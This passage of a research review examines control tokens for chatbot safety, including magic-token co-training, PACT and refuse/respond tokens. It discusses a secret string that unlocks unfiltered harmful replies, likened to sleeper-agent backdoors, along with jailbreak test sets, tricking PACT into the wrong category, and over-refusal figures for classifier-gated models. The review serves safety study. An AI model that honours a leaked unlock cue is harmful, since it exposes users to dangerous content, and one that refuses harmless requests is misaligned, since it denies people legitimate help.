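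Canary, one of two models trained on the dataset, reads a conversation and generates a token for the safety label, followed by the relevant rules of thumb unless the label is casual. Its best version, which was first trained on moral judgements, predicted the right label 77.1% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the same base model without that earlier training.

Kim and colleagues then put Canary's rules into the prompts of GPT-3 and of Instruct GPT-3, a version trained to follow instructions. They left out the label, so the experiment tested written guidance chosen for each conversation. Human judges compared replies with and without the rules in 600 conversations, and preferred the replies with rules two to three times as often, both for prosociality and overall. With the rules, plain GPT-3 matched Instruct GPT-3 overall and beat it on prosociality. But Canary had classed all 600 conversations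 as something other than casual, so the test couldn't show what happens when Canary supplies a rule for an innocent remark, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge it can do by mistake.

The other model, Prost, is a chatbot trained on ProsocialDialog together with several sets of ordinary chat. One version writes a rule of thumb and then its reply. Judges compared it with other models on 400 conversations:

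| Comparison (overall preference) | Prost with rules | Tie | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against GPT-3 | 75.2% | 14.1% | 10.7% |
| Against Instruct GPT-3 | 59.1% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Against Prost without rules | 29.6% | 48.3% | 21.9% |

The comparisons with GPT-3 were uneven, because Prost had trained on conversations of this kind and neither version of GPT-3 had seen any. The comparison between the two versions of Prost is fairer. It is also the closest test here of a predicted token, although the model predicts a whole sentence instead. Predicting the sentence gave a modest benefit.

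The rules had a larger effect on replies to the offensive Reddit comments that Baheti and colleagues had collected. A classifier judged that Prost disagreed in 38.7% of its replies with rules and 14.8% without them, compared with 3.3% for Instruct GPT-3. It also marked 19.3% of Prost's replies as offensive with rules, compared with 6.0% without. Kim and colleagues suspect that many of the replies were wrongly marked as offensive, since a reply that rejects a slur often has to repeat the idea.

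Training on ProsocialDialog did not make models reliable in ordinary conversation. In *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, Das and Srihari (2024) fine-tuned four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2, on ProsocialDialog and then on Empathetic Dialogues, a collection of everyday conversations about feelings. They sampled 500 replies from each model in each setting and classified them with a model trained on ProsocialDialog. A considerable share of the replies to casual prompts still fell into the caution and intervention classes. For T5-base, a smaller model fine-tuned the same way, 34.9% of replies fell into the four classes other than casual, including 6.5% in "needs intervention".

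That is weaker evidence against ProsocialDialog than it sounds, because the models saw only the previous message and may have lost some of what they learned in the first round of fine-tuning during the second. The classifier also agreed only moderately with human checks.

Das and Srihari's proposed remedy uses ProsocialDialog's labels as control tokens, trains the model to rank good replies above deliberately bad ones, and uses a classifier to help choose the final reply. Together these cut the 34.9% figure to 13.7%, but no experiment removed only the tokens, so their contribution is unknown. A classifier trained on ProsocialDialog scored the results, and Xu and colleagues had already warned that a system looks perfect when it is evaluated with its own classifier.

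### Tags throughout pretraining

The strongest early result for control tokens came from a 2023 pretraining study by Korbak and colleagues. They trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens of text. They used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of the sentence depending on whether its score passed a threshold. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker. They repeated the experiment with personal information, such as names and email addresses, and with violations of Python's style guide.

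The average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with the markers. The same classifier set the markers and produced these scores, so neither score counts toxic text that it missed. In a ten-round adversarial test, an instruction-following model wrote prompts intended to draw out offensive text or personal information. Models trained with markers scored up to ten times better than ordinary ones, but their scores worsened with every round and did not level off.

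Training with the markers reduced general ability only a little. The models were slightly better than ordinary ones at guessing the last word of a passage and nearly matched them on a set of language-understanding tasks. They fell behind on programming problems, where filtering the training data worked better. Filtering was also competitive on safety, but for personal information and code it moved the model's output further from that of a much more capable model. Korbak and colleagues used this distance as a rough measure of lost ability.

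Conditioning did much better here than in Gehman and colleagues' 2020 experiment with GPT-2 because the markers were present throughout pretraining and applied to single sentences. Korbak and colleagues found that sentence-level markers worked substantially better than one marker per document, which Gehman and colleagues had used.

They also tested the timing by taking ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and introducing the markers only for the rest.

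| When the markers were present | Tokens of marked text | Personal-information score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth | about 300 million | 0.0023 |

The gap was wider against the adversary. On personal information, a model trained with markers throughout took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better to teach a model good behaviour from the start than to have it learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. The results fit that view, but the models that got the markers earlier also saw more marked text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Even a tenth of the training budget is far more than fine-tuning normally gets. The study also has no comparison with RLHF. Korbak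 and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because their results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

Marking the whole corpus with control tokens may not be necessary. Korbak and colleagues point to Google's PaLM 2 technical report (2023), which describes good results on toxicity from marking only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### Instructions and over-refusal

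Most of these models continued text or imitated online chat and had no training in following instructions, so researchers couldn't test whether control tokens improved on a system prompt asking for the same behaviour. Instruct GPT-3 could follow instructions, but Kim and colleagues gave it rules in its prompt rather than training it with control tokens.

The problematic prompts were also different, being mostly insults, prejudices and accounts of bad behaviour, and few asked for anything. A toxicity score does not help with a request like the paracetamol question, because a calm, polite explanation of how to poison someone would pass.

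The experiments also lacked a set of harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. XSTest, which includes such prompts, appeared only in 2023, and CoCoNot, which also does, appeared a year later. The closest substitute is that Xu and colleagues counted how often their chatbots changed the subject. In friendly conversations with people, the version of BlenderBot fine-tuned to change the subject never did. Given messages from Reddit, it changed the subject 66.1% of the time, and a version trained to do this from the start changed it 97.2% of the time. Reddit does contain more unsafe messages, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure how many of these changes of subject were warranted.

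The researchers asked people which chatbot they would rather talk to at length. A version of BlenderBot that changed the subject lost to the original by 46% to 54%, which is within the range of chance. A version that gave a stock apology lost by 40% to 60%, which is outside it. The wording of an evasion evidently mattered to people, and later user studies examined its effect with real refusals.

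## Experiments in which the operator supplies the token

Si and colleagues introduced magic-token co-training in August 2025. The early experiments had too few good replies, so this method has the model write them itself before training starts.

### How magic-token co-training works

Si and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. They took about 11,000 English prompts from a public safety dataset and asked the model to write three replies to each in a single answer: one constructive, one unfiltered and one refusing. Their instruction included a safety policy with 14 categories of risk, such as hate speech and self-harm. They also told the model that the replies were for internal research and that it must never refuse the task.

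This produced 10,977 sets of three replies. Each reply became a training example, with a random string in the system prompt marking its type, so the model had to use the string to predict the reply. The researchers included each example twice, once with the model's written reasoning and once without, so that the finished model could work either way. This gave them about 66,000 safety examples, which they mixed with about 40,000 ordinary chat examples. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the mixture for five epochs.

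For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of Qwen3-8B without tokens, using the same chat data. One copy learned from constructive replies that Qwen3-8B had written separately, rather than in sets of three ("single-direction" data). Another learned from only the constructive replies in the sets of three, not the unfiltered replies or refusals. The researchers then trained this second copy further with DPO on ranked pairs from those sets.

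### The score and the main results

Si and colleagues compare the models by a constructive safety score. Each reply earns 0 points if it is unsafe, 1 if it is a refusal and 2 if it is constructive, and the score is the total divided by the maximum possible. A model that answers ten prompts with six constructive replies and four refusals scores (12 + 4) / 20 = 0.80. A model with eight constructive replies and two unsafe ones also scores 16 / 20 = 0.80, although a fifth of its replies could do harm. The score treats one constructive reply and one unsafe reply as equal to two refusals, which few operators would accept for a question about poisons.

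The table gives average scores, out of 100, on five English test sets and four Chinese ones. Several contain jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safety training.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 78.29 | 73.66 |
| Constructive replies written on their own | 77.55 | 66.60 |
| Constructive replies from the sets of three | 93.03 | 89.13 |
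| The same, followed by DPO | 97.58 | 92.80 |
| Token co-training, constructive token | 97.55 | 95.03 |

Most of the gain comes from how Qwen3-8B wrote the replies. In English, replacing single-direction data with constructive replies from the sets of three adds 15.5 points, and token co-training adds another 4.5. In Chinese, the gains are 22.5 and 5.9 points. Training on constructive replies written on their own made the model slightly worse in English, and clearly worse in Chinese, than it was without safety fine-tuning.

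Si and colleagues think the model writes a better constructive reply when it also writes an unfiltered one and a refusal, because it has to keep the three distinct. That's plausible, but the instruction for the sets of three also described what a constructive reply should contain and told the model to analyse every input thoroughly. If the single-direction instruction was less detailed, some of the 15.5 points may come from clearer instructions.

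Even the remaining 4.5 points can't all be attributed to the token. The co-trained model was trained on three times as many safety examples as the model trained only on constructive replies, and both were trained for five epochs. About three-quarters of the gap comes from the 300 prompts of HarmBench, where the constructive-only model scored 77.3 and the co-trained model scored 94.8. The two models scored about the same on XSTest. In theory, training on the constructive replies alone has the same optimum as conditioning on the constructive token, so the difference probably comes from the extra training or from something the co-trained model learned from the replies that the other model wasn't trained on.

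Token co-training and DPO performed about equally well in English. DPO scored higher on the English jailbreaks (97.75 against 95.50), and co-training scored higher on HarmBench (94.83 against 93.17). The researchers tried only one DPO configuration and give no margins of error, so neither difference is good evidence that one method is better. Co-training's practical advantage is that it needs one stage of training instead of two, and the resulting model can still switch to other kinds of reply.

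### How reliably the token switches replies

Si and colleagues ran the English tests once with each token and classified the replies.

| Token in the system prompt | Constructive replies | Unsafe replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusal | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The unfiltered token is the least reliable, partly because some of the prompts are harmless. Under this token, half of the replies to XSTest were safe, and most of those were replies to harmless prompts. On the unsafe XSTest prompts, 71% of the replies were unsafe.

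With the refusal token, the model gave no unsafe replies, but these figures work out to a constructive safety score of only about 56. Qwen3-8B without this training scored 78, even though it gave many unsafe replies to jailbreaks. A model that refused everything could not score above 50. For an operator who mainly wants to avoid harm, the share of unsafe replies is therefore a better first measure than the score.

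XSTest also gives a rough measure of over-refusal. Under the constructive token, the model refused about 1% of all 450 prompts, so it refused at most about 3% of the 250 harmless ones. Under the refusal token, it refused 84% of the 450, so it must have refused at least about 70% of the harmless ones, even if it refused all 200 unsafe ones. Si and colleagues intend a separate classifier to insert the refusal token when a prompt looks dangerous. In their tests, however, they applied the token to every prompt in a test set, so the results don't include the classifier's mistakes.

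### Wrong and missing tokens

An operator's software may send the wrong string or leave out the system prompt. Si and colleagues tested both errors on a version of the model trained on English and Chinese data together.

| System prompt | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 97.45 | 95.13 |
| Random string | 90.83 | 88.27 |
| None | 93.97 | 91.51 |

Without a token, the model mostly behaved as it did with the constructive token. Si and colleagues attribute this safe default to habits inherited from Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning evidently contributed too, since Qwen3-8B scored nearly 16 points lower in English than the co-trained model did without a system prompt.

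A random string lowered the score more than omitting the token did. The model may have treated the string as a mixture of the three real tokens, one of which elicits unfiltered replies. On the English jailbreaks, the score with a random string fell to 83.35. That could mean up to 17% unsafe replies if there were no refusals, or no unsafe replies if a third were refusals. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether an invalid token is a safety problem.

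The random-string test covers a user's mistake or blind guess, but not a leak of the real string for unfiltered replies, which would turn off the model's safe behaviour on most harmful prompts. Si and colleagues discuss the resemblance to "sleeper agents", models that other researchers trained to behave harmfully when given a hidden cue. They respond that magic tokens are documented instructions for secure, auditable systems. But anyone who obtained both the model and the string could use them outside such a system. Qihoo 360 withheld the full model because of its unfiltered mode, according to *LLMs Safety Control*, the company's repository for the method. It instead released TinyR1-Safety-8B, which has no unfiltered mode and uses plain-text instructions to switch between types of reply.

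### Tokens for regional policies

The version trained on both languages had an additional token for the safety policy, either "policy:en-US" or "policy:zh-CN". The American policy was the one with 14 risk categories, and the Chinese one followed an official list of risks for generative AI services. The combined model scored within 0.1 points of the separate English and Chinese models, so learning both policies had little effect on its score.

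These results don't show how much the policy token contributed. The prompt's language already indicates which policy applies, so the model could have scored just as well without using the token. A better test would pair English prompts with the Chinese policy and Chinese prompts with the American one, then check whether the replies changed where the policies disagree. Even then, the constructive safety score would be of limited use, because it measures whether a reply is safe and constructive, not which country's rules it follows.

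### What the first word reveals

Si and colleagues also tried to measure how sharply the tokens separate the three kinds of reply inside the model. They recorded the scores the model gives every possible first token of its reply, then grouped these sets of scores by the kind of reply that followed. For each reply, let a be its average distance from others of the same kind and b its average distance from the nearest other kind. Its separation is

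(b − a) / max(a, b)

which runs from −1 to 1. If a is 0.40 and b is 0.46, the separation is 0.13. Averaged over 3,000 replies to English jailbreaks, 1,000 under each token, the co-trained model reached 0.131. Qwen3-8B had 0.033 and the DPO model −0.013.

The co-trained model's separation score is about four times Qwen3-8B's, but still low on a scale that ends at 1. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the co-trained model answered under three different tokens while the other models answered only in their default way. The co-trained model's separation fell to 0.051 with a random string and 0.031 with no string, close to that of Qwen3-8B. The DPO model was about as safe with no separation, so this measure is a poor indicator of safety.

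This suggests that the token affects how a reply begins, but a result in *SafeSteer* (2026) is a reason not to conclude more. A search for safety-related tokens in the first position of another Qwen model's replies found only the openings of refusals, such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". Two replies can begin differently and still contain the same dangerous detail later.

### Results from outside judges

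All the scores so far come from the researchers' own classifier, which agreed with their manual checks on 97.5% of replies. Si and colleagues published the paper at the AAAI 2026 conference, and an extended version adds judges from outside the team. Three open safety classifiers vote on whether each reply is safe. Two language models grade its helpfulness from 0 to 5, and their average grade is rescaled to a number h between 0 and 1. A combined score, CoSA, averages these numbers over all replies, counting h as positive for a safe reply and negative for an unsafe one.

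| Model | Safe replies | Helpfulness | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.8% | 0.497 | 0.011 |
| Co-trained model, constructive token | 97.4% | 0.224 | 0.197 |
| TinyR1-Safety-8B, constructive mode | 96.7% | 0.239 | 0.205 |
| TinyR1-Safety-8B, adherence mode | 62.4% | 0.550 | −0.059 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 97.6% | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.9% | 0.480 | 0.047 |

The outside judges confirm that the co-trained model is much safer than Qwen3-8B. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, its share of safe replies rose from 31% to 93%. (Qwen3-8B's results on HarmBench in this table exactly match those of a different model in the team's next paper, so one entry may be a copying error. Leaving HarmBench out would make the safety gain larger.)

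Helpfulness fell by more than half. Much of that drop was inevitable, because the outside graders were told to ignore ethics and judge only how fully a reply answered the question, so a complete recipe for a poison would get full marks. Even so, the two kinds of judge differed widely on HarmBench. The co-trained model had a constructive safety score of 96, which requires at least 92% of its replies to have counted as constructive, while the outside graders gave its HarmBench replies an average helpfulness of 0.029.

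Both results can be right. Suppose someone asks how to build a bomb, and the model explains the law and suggests a chemistry course. Si and colleagues' classifier may accept that reply as constructive, while the helpfulness graders may mark it down for not answering the question. Neither evaluation measures whether the person had a legitimate need, as someone asking about paracetamol might, and whether the reply met it.

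By the outside judges' figures, the co-trained model is also fairly close to gpt-oss-120b, which Si and colleagues suggest relies too much on refusals. The two models are equally safe and differ by 0.024 in helpfulness and 0.043 in CoSA. However, gpt-oss-120b was itself one of the two helpfulness graders.

The adherence mode of TinyR1-Safety-8B, which is for general assistance, made the model less safe than Qwen3-8B. Removing the unfiltered mode therefore did not make every remaining mode safe for problematic prompts.

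The outside judges graded only the co-trained model for both languages and a related model that was released. They did not grade the models trained on constructive replies alone or with DPO, so the main comparisons (the effect of the data versus the token, and co-training versus DPO) still depend on the in-house classifier.

### Other models and other kinds of switch

The magic-token experiments fine-tune only Qwen3-8B. Qihoo 360, the company that ran them, has since applied what it calls the Control Token method to a larger model, *MergeR1-32B*, with plain instructions such as "Safety Mode: Positive." It reports an average constructive safety score of 89.5 on four public test sets, compared with 64.5 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and slightly better results on difficult science questions. The magic-token paper doesn't test general ability, so the science result is some reassurance that the method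 doesn't harm it. But there is no version of MergeR1 trained on the same data without the switch, so the comparison can't isolate the switch's effect, and all the figures come from Qihoo 360.

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that a supplied switch can work. The researchers, at the University of Tokyo, added a "safety bit" halfway through the layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The bit acts as a control token, although it is inside the model and never appears in the text. For each ordinary prompt, the researchers trained the model to give a helpful reply when the bit was 1 and a stock refusal when it was 0. They then tested the model on XSTest.

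| Setting | Harmless prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set to 0 by hand | 0.0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the model's own classifier | 32.8% | 99.5% |

Switching by hand worked almost perfectly, but the classifier was so cautious that the model declined about two-thirds of the harmless prompts. Si and colleagues' plan to let a classifier insert the refusal token carries the same risk. Feng and colleagues also had no setting for constructive replies. With the bit at 1, the model refused about as many unsafe prompts as before and had not learned a better way to answer the rest.

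Some methods leave the model's own parameters unchanged. *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a single prefix (4,096 numbers, for example) to reduce over-refusal, and reports a better balance of safety and helpfulness across nine models. The prefix improves one way of behaving rather than selecting among several. *MOSAIC* also trains only its control tokens, but gives each category of request its own.

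### A different action for each category of risk

The operator uses a magic token in the system prompt to choose one kind of reply for a whole application. A medical chatbot needs finer control, because it should explain how morphine relieves pain but refuse to explain how to make fentanyl at home. The same team (Si, Sun and colleagues) proposed a method called PACT for such cases in *Beyond Static Alignment* (February 2026). PACT lets the operator assign an action to each category of risk: comply, guide (give a constructive reply) or reject.

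PACT has two levels of policy. A global policy covers critical risks, such as child sexual exploitation, terrorism and chemical weapons. The model learns this policy in training, and the operator can only choose between guiding and rejecting. A user policy, written in the system prompt, covers less serious categories, such as gambling or horror fiction, and allows all three actions.

The model first writes out whether the prompt falls under the global policy. If it does, the model takes the global action and ignores the user policy. Otherwise, the model looks for a matching category in the user policy, writes down the action listed for it, and then replies. If the prompt fits several categories with different actions, a priority rule determines the action. If no category fits, the model uses the global setting.

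Let t be the operator's policy, k the category and c the action. For a prompt x and a reply y, the model learns

p(k, c, y | x, t) = p(k | x, t) × p(c | x, k, t) × p(y | x, k, c, t)

In the first factor, the model classifies the prompt, and in the last it writes the reply. The middle factor should be a lookup that gives the listed action a probability of 1 once the model has the category. So the operator supplies the rule, and the model predicts the category that triggers it.

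The researchers again used Qwen3-8B, both to write the data and as the model to train. It classified each prompt under the global policy and a sample of user policies, then wrote one reply for each of the three actions. This let the researchers vary the action assigned to a category and train on the matching reply. They also included examples in which the operator tries to make the model comply with a prompt that poses a critical risk, and trained the model to reject such prompts. The full training set had 573,435 examples, about 514,000 of them built from risky prompts.

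On general safety tests with the global policy alone, PACT did about as well as the simpler TinyR1-Safety-8B in constructive mode. It gave 95.9% safe replies, with a helpfulness of 0.259 and a CoSA score of 0.201.

A more informative experiment changed the global action of a single trained model:

| Global action | Safe replies | Helpfulness | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 98.4% | 0.169 | 0.140 |
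| Guide | 95.9% | 0.259 | 0.201 |

Guiding made the replies more helpful, but the unsafe share rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. Si and colleagues present this as a good trade-off because CoSA improves. An operator might reasonably prefer the lower unsafe share for biological weapons, but a single setting for all critical risks applies the same choice to others, such as financial fraud.

To test control by category, the team generated 5,361 prompts in five categories PACT had not seen in training, including political satire, gambling and workplace conflict. They randomly set each prompt's category to "comply" or "guide". They also used CoSApien, a set of prompts from other researchers that covers five professional scenarios with different rules about what to allow. The figures below are CoSA scores and exclude prompts that triggered the global policy.

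| Model | New categories, set to comply | New categories, set to guide | CoSApien average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 0.885 | 0.228 | 0.680 |
| TinyR1-Safety-8B, constructive mode | 0.277 | 0.243 | 0.685 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.541 | 0.309 | 0.596 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.486 | 0.309 | 0.648 |

PACT's score changed far more with the assigned action than the other models' scores did, which is good evidence that it follows the policy even for new categories. The written classification is important, since the average over the two settings fell from 0.557 to 0.234 without it. It would still be useful to know how often PACT took the assigned action, because CoSA mixes obedience with helpfulness and safety.

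Results on CoSApien were less encouraging. PACT did better than TinyR1-Safety-8B on content that the scenario allowed (0.959 against 0.887) but worse on content it disallowed (0.150 against 0.281), and their averages were almost equal. The strong result therefore comes from prompts generated by the team's own model, which also generated most of the training prompts. On CoSApien, which other people built, finer control had no overall advantage over using one constructive mode for everything, though the test has only 179 usable prompts.

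PACT's global policy can also fail, although the paper calls it non-overridable. On prompts that triggered the policy, PACT's replies were safe 99.4% of the time in the team's own test and 83.3% of the time in the permissive scenarios of CoSApien. Few prompts triggered it (about 7% overall), so the second figure is uncertain. TinyR1-Safety-8B in constructive mode gave safe replies to all of the same CoSApien prompts.

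Si and colleagues list three ways PACT can fail: it misclassifies the prompt, looks up the wrong action, or writes a reply that doesn't match the action it declared. If each step worked 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 91% of the time. Writing out the steps lets a developer see which one failed, but it makes every output longer. It also gives attackers a new target, because they can get the wrong action by tricking the model into writing the wrong category, without changing the operator's policy.

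## Experiments in which the model predicts the token

When a person or software chooses the control token, its usefulness depends on how good that choice is. Jain and colleagues train the language model itself to choose the token. They put a *refuse* token before every training reply that declines a request and a *respond* token before every other reply.

The model gives each control token a probability before picking one, so the operator gets an estimate of how likely a refusal is and can also override the choice.

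### One question at two thresholds

By default, the model samples its token. If it gives *refuse* a probability of 0.3, it picks that token about three times in ten. Jain and colleagues replace this lottery with a threshold T between 0 and 1. The software emits *refuse* if

p(refuse | x) > T

and *respond* if not.

Suppose that p(refuse | x) is 0.3 for the question about when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. This number is invented, but the replies below come from an illustration by Jain and colleagues. With T = 0.1, the software emits *refuse*, and the model explains that H.G. Wells wrote the novel. With T = 0.5, it emits *respond*, and the model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952, the year Ralph Ellison published a different book, *Invisible Man*. The same model gives both replies, so it could have given the correction in either case.

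A low T means more refusals and a high T means fewer, with no further training.

A logit bias adds a fixed number b to the raw score of the *refuse* token, which multiplies the odds of a refusal by e^b. If the software always picks the more likely of the two tokens, adding a bias of log 9, or about 2.2, has the same effect as setting a threshold of 0.1 on the probability of *refuse*.

### Results on CoCoNot

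For their main experiments, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 8B on about 200,000 ordinary chat examples mixed with CoCoNot's refusals. Some versions also had CoCoNot's contrast examples. The main measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2R / (2R + W + M)

Here R is the number of correct refusals, W is the number of wrong refusals and M is the number of missed refusals. A perfect model scores 1, but a model that refused everything would still score 0.84 because most of the test prompts call for a refusal. The share of harmless contrast prompts that a model refuses is therefore at least as informative as this score.

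| Fine-tuning data | Token | F1 | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless contrast prompts refused | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | None | 0.644 | 55.2% | 1.3% | 0.619 |
| Chat and refusals | None | 0.900 | 99.2% | 31.8% | 0.615 |
| Chat and refusals | *Refuse* or *respond* | 0.914 | 99.5% | 32.9% | 0.610 |
| Chat, refusals and contrast examples | None | 0.918 | 99.2% | 18.2% | 0.616 |
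| Chat, refusals and contrast examples | *Refuse* or *respond* | 0.940 | 99.5% | 13.3% | 0.620 |
| Chat, refusals and contrast examples | Five refusal tokens and *respond* | 0.935 | 99.2% | 11.6% | 0.620 |

These results use ordinary sampling, with no threshold. When the data included contrast examples, the token raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940. The published rates imply that mistakes fell from about 162 to about 119, as the model answered about 19 more of the harmless prompts and declined about 25 more of the prompts it should decline.

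Almost all of this gain came from the four categories other than unsafe prompts, such as questions with no determinate answer, where the refusal rate rose from 80.4% to 85.8%. Every model trained on refusals declined at least 99% of CoCoNot's unsafe prompts, so those prompts were evidently too easy to show whether a predicted token helps with harmful requests.

The last column gives the average score on several standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The scores stay between 0.610 and 0.620, so the token did not visibly reduce general ability.

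Jain and colleagues report a standard error below 0.002 for F1, but this covers repeated generation and judging, not repeated training. Their results on two other models suggest that the benefit varies. On Llama 3.1, the token raised F1 from 0.920 to 0.944 and cut refusals of contrast prompts from 19.1% to 11.4%. On Mistral's 7B model, F1 barely changed (0.936 to 0.939), and refusals of contrast prompts rose from 12.1% to 14.5%. The reduction in over-refusal, the most attractive result for an operator, therefore appeared in two closely related Llama models but not in the Mistral model.

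### The effect of contrast examples

The contrast examples mattered more than the token. Adding about 1,000 of them cut refusals of harmless contrast prompts from 31.8% to 18.2% without the token. Without the contrast examples, the token increased refusals in all five categories and slightly increased over-refusal. This makes sense, because a model that has never seen harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones is unlikely to predict *respond* for them.

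Because CoCoNot has so few contrast examples, Jain and colleagues also built a more balanced dataset about dates. They used Llama-3 70B to write about 2,000 questions from recent news articles, with phrases like "last month" that a model can't resolve without knowing today's date. They used it to write about 2,000 more from articles published between 1990 and 2020, this time with the full date in each question. They paired the first set with refusals and the second with answers.

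They then added these examples to Alpaca, a chat dataset with almost no refusals. Adding only the refusals made the model decline about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from about 0%. It also declined about 50% of CoCoNot's other refusal prompts, up from about 40%. As few as 200 refusals caused some spillover. The *refuse* token reduced the spillover when the data had few refusals, but helped less as their number grew. Adding one contrast example per refusal prevented the spillover.

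The contrast answers came from Llama-3 70B, which was instructed to answer no matter what and to make up information if necessary, partly to avoid copying the articles. The fine-tuned model therefore learned to answer dated questions from replies that may have been false. The experiment measured how often it refused trivia questions, not how often it answered them correctly, so some of the drop in refusals could have come from giving more wrong answers.

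### A token for each reason to refuse

One version of the method has five refusal tokens, one for each CoCoNot category, plus a *respond* token. When Jain and colleagues blocked one refusal token at a time, refusals in that category fell and the other categories hardly changed. The exception was Humanizing, the category for requests that treat the model as a person. Many of its prompts ask for financial advice, such as stock tips. A model can decline those because it has no live prices, because it can't see the person's portfolio, or because bad advice is risky, so another refusal token can still apply when one is blocked.

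An operator can also make the model stricter in selected categories. The rule has two steps:

1. Find the most probable of the five refusal tokens. If it belongs to a selected category and its probability is above T, emit it.
2. Otherwise, emit the most probable of all six tokens, which may be *respond*.

Suppose someone asks whether to sell their shares, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to *respond*, 0.20 to Humanizing, 0.15 to Unsupported and 0.10 to Safety. The operator has selected Humanizing with T = 0.1. Humanizing is the most likely refusal token and is above the threshold, so the model declines, even though *respond* was far more probable. If Humanizing and Unsupported swap values, Unsupported becomes the most likely refusal token. The operator hasn't selected it, so the rule falls back to *respond* and the model gives the advice. The total probability of refusing is 0.45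 in both cases, so a small shift in probability between refusal tokens can reverse the outcome.

Adding up the refusal probabilities and comparing the sum with T avoids this, but removes separate control over each category. With this rule and T = 0.6, F1 rose from 0.938 to 0.946.

The category rule did equally well in a test that selected Humanizing and Indeterminate, the two categories with the lowest refusal rates:

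| Setting | F1 | Humanizing refused | Indeterminate refused | Harmless contrast prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category tokens, no threshold | 0.935 | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Category tokens, T = 0.1 for both categories | 0.946 | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |
| Single *refuse* token, no threshold | 0.940 | 87.8% | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| Single *refuse* token, T = 0.1 | 0.938 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |

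The category thresholds increased refusals where the operator wanted them and barely changed over-refusal. Applying the same threshold to the single token made the model stricter about everything, and it refused 22.8% of the harmless prompts.

This comparison favors the category tokens in two ways. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold for these tokens by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 on the CoCoNot test prompts themselves, so the 0.946 is probably a little higher than it would be on new prompts. They also used a threshold of 0.1 for the single token, which did better with no threshold. A fairer test would tune both on one set of prompts and compare them on another. Tuning takes little compute, since it needs only the model's first token for each prompt.

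### When the reply contradicts the token

The token makes a kind of reply likely but doesn't guarantee it. Jain and colleagues counted the disagreements for the single-token model on CoCoNot:

| Token generated | Judged a refusal | Judged an answer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refuse* | 1,019 | 29 | 2.8% |
| *Respond* | 46 | 277 | 14.2% |

Many of the 29 cases come from the Humanizing category. For example, when asked for its personal opinion on climate change, the model generated a refusal token, explained that it had no opinions, and then summarised the scientific consensus. The judge had instructions to count a disclaimer followed by an answer as an answer, so it recorded this as a failure of the token. But the token did change the reply, because the model gave no disclaimer when the token was absent.

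A constructive reply to a problematic prompt often declines one thing and helps with another, so neither *refuse* nor *respond* describes it. Jain and colleagues had no token for such replies, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model can learn to predict when a constructive reply is the right one.

The token made the model somewhat more consistent. Over five attempts at each prompt, the model with the token gave the same type of reply every time for 87% of prompts, compared with 81% for the model without it.

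The 46 refusals after *respond* matter to an operator who wants fewer refusals, because blocking the *refuse* token can't remove them. The effect is easier to see on XSTest, whose prompts differ from the training data:

| Version of the model | Harmless prompts fully refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| No token | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Single *refuse* token | 16.4% | 90.5% |
| Single *refuse* token, blocked | 5.6% | 63.5% |
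| Category tokens | 12.0% | 88.5% |
| Category tokens, all blocked | 6.8% | 72.5% |

Even with *refuse* blocked, the model refused nearly two-thirds of the unsafe prompts. This gives some protection against a user who manages to insert the *respond* token, though Jain and colleagues expect hosted services to prevent that attack by not letting users enter special tokens. It also limits how far raising the threshold T can reduce refusals. In the experiment with dated questions, wrong refusals never fell below about 35%, however high T was.

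With the token in normal use, the gain on XSTest was about one percentage point in each direction, much smaller than on CoCoNot. The category tokens gave a larger improvement, but it is doubtful because Jain and colleagues found that the model sometimes declined for a reason unrelated to safety, and GPT-4, which judged this test, then marked the reply as compliance.

### Whether the probability means what it says

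T = 0.2 means "refuse if there is at least a 20% chance that a refusal is needed" only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 80% of the prompts given a refusal probability of 0.8 should lead to a refusal. The expected calibration error groups prompts by predicted probability and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. If the prompts at 0.8 led to refusals only 60% of the time, that group's gap would be 0.2.

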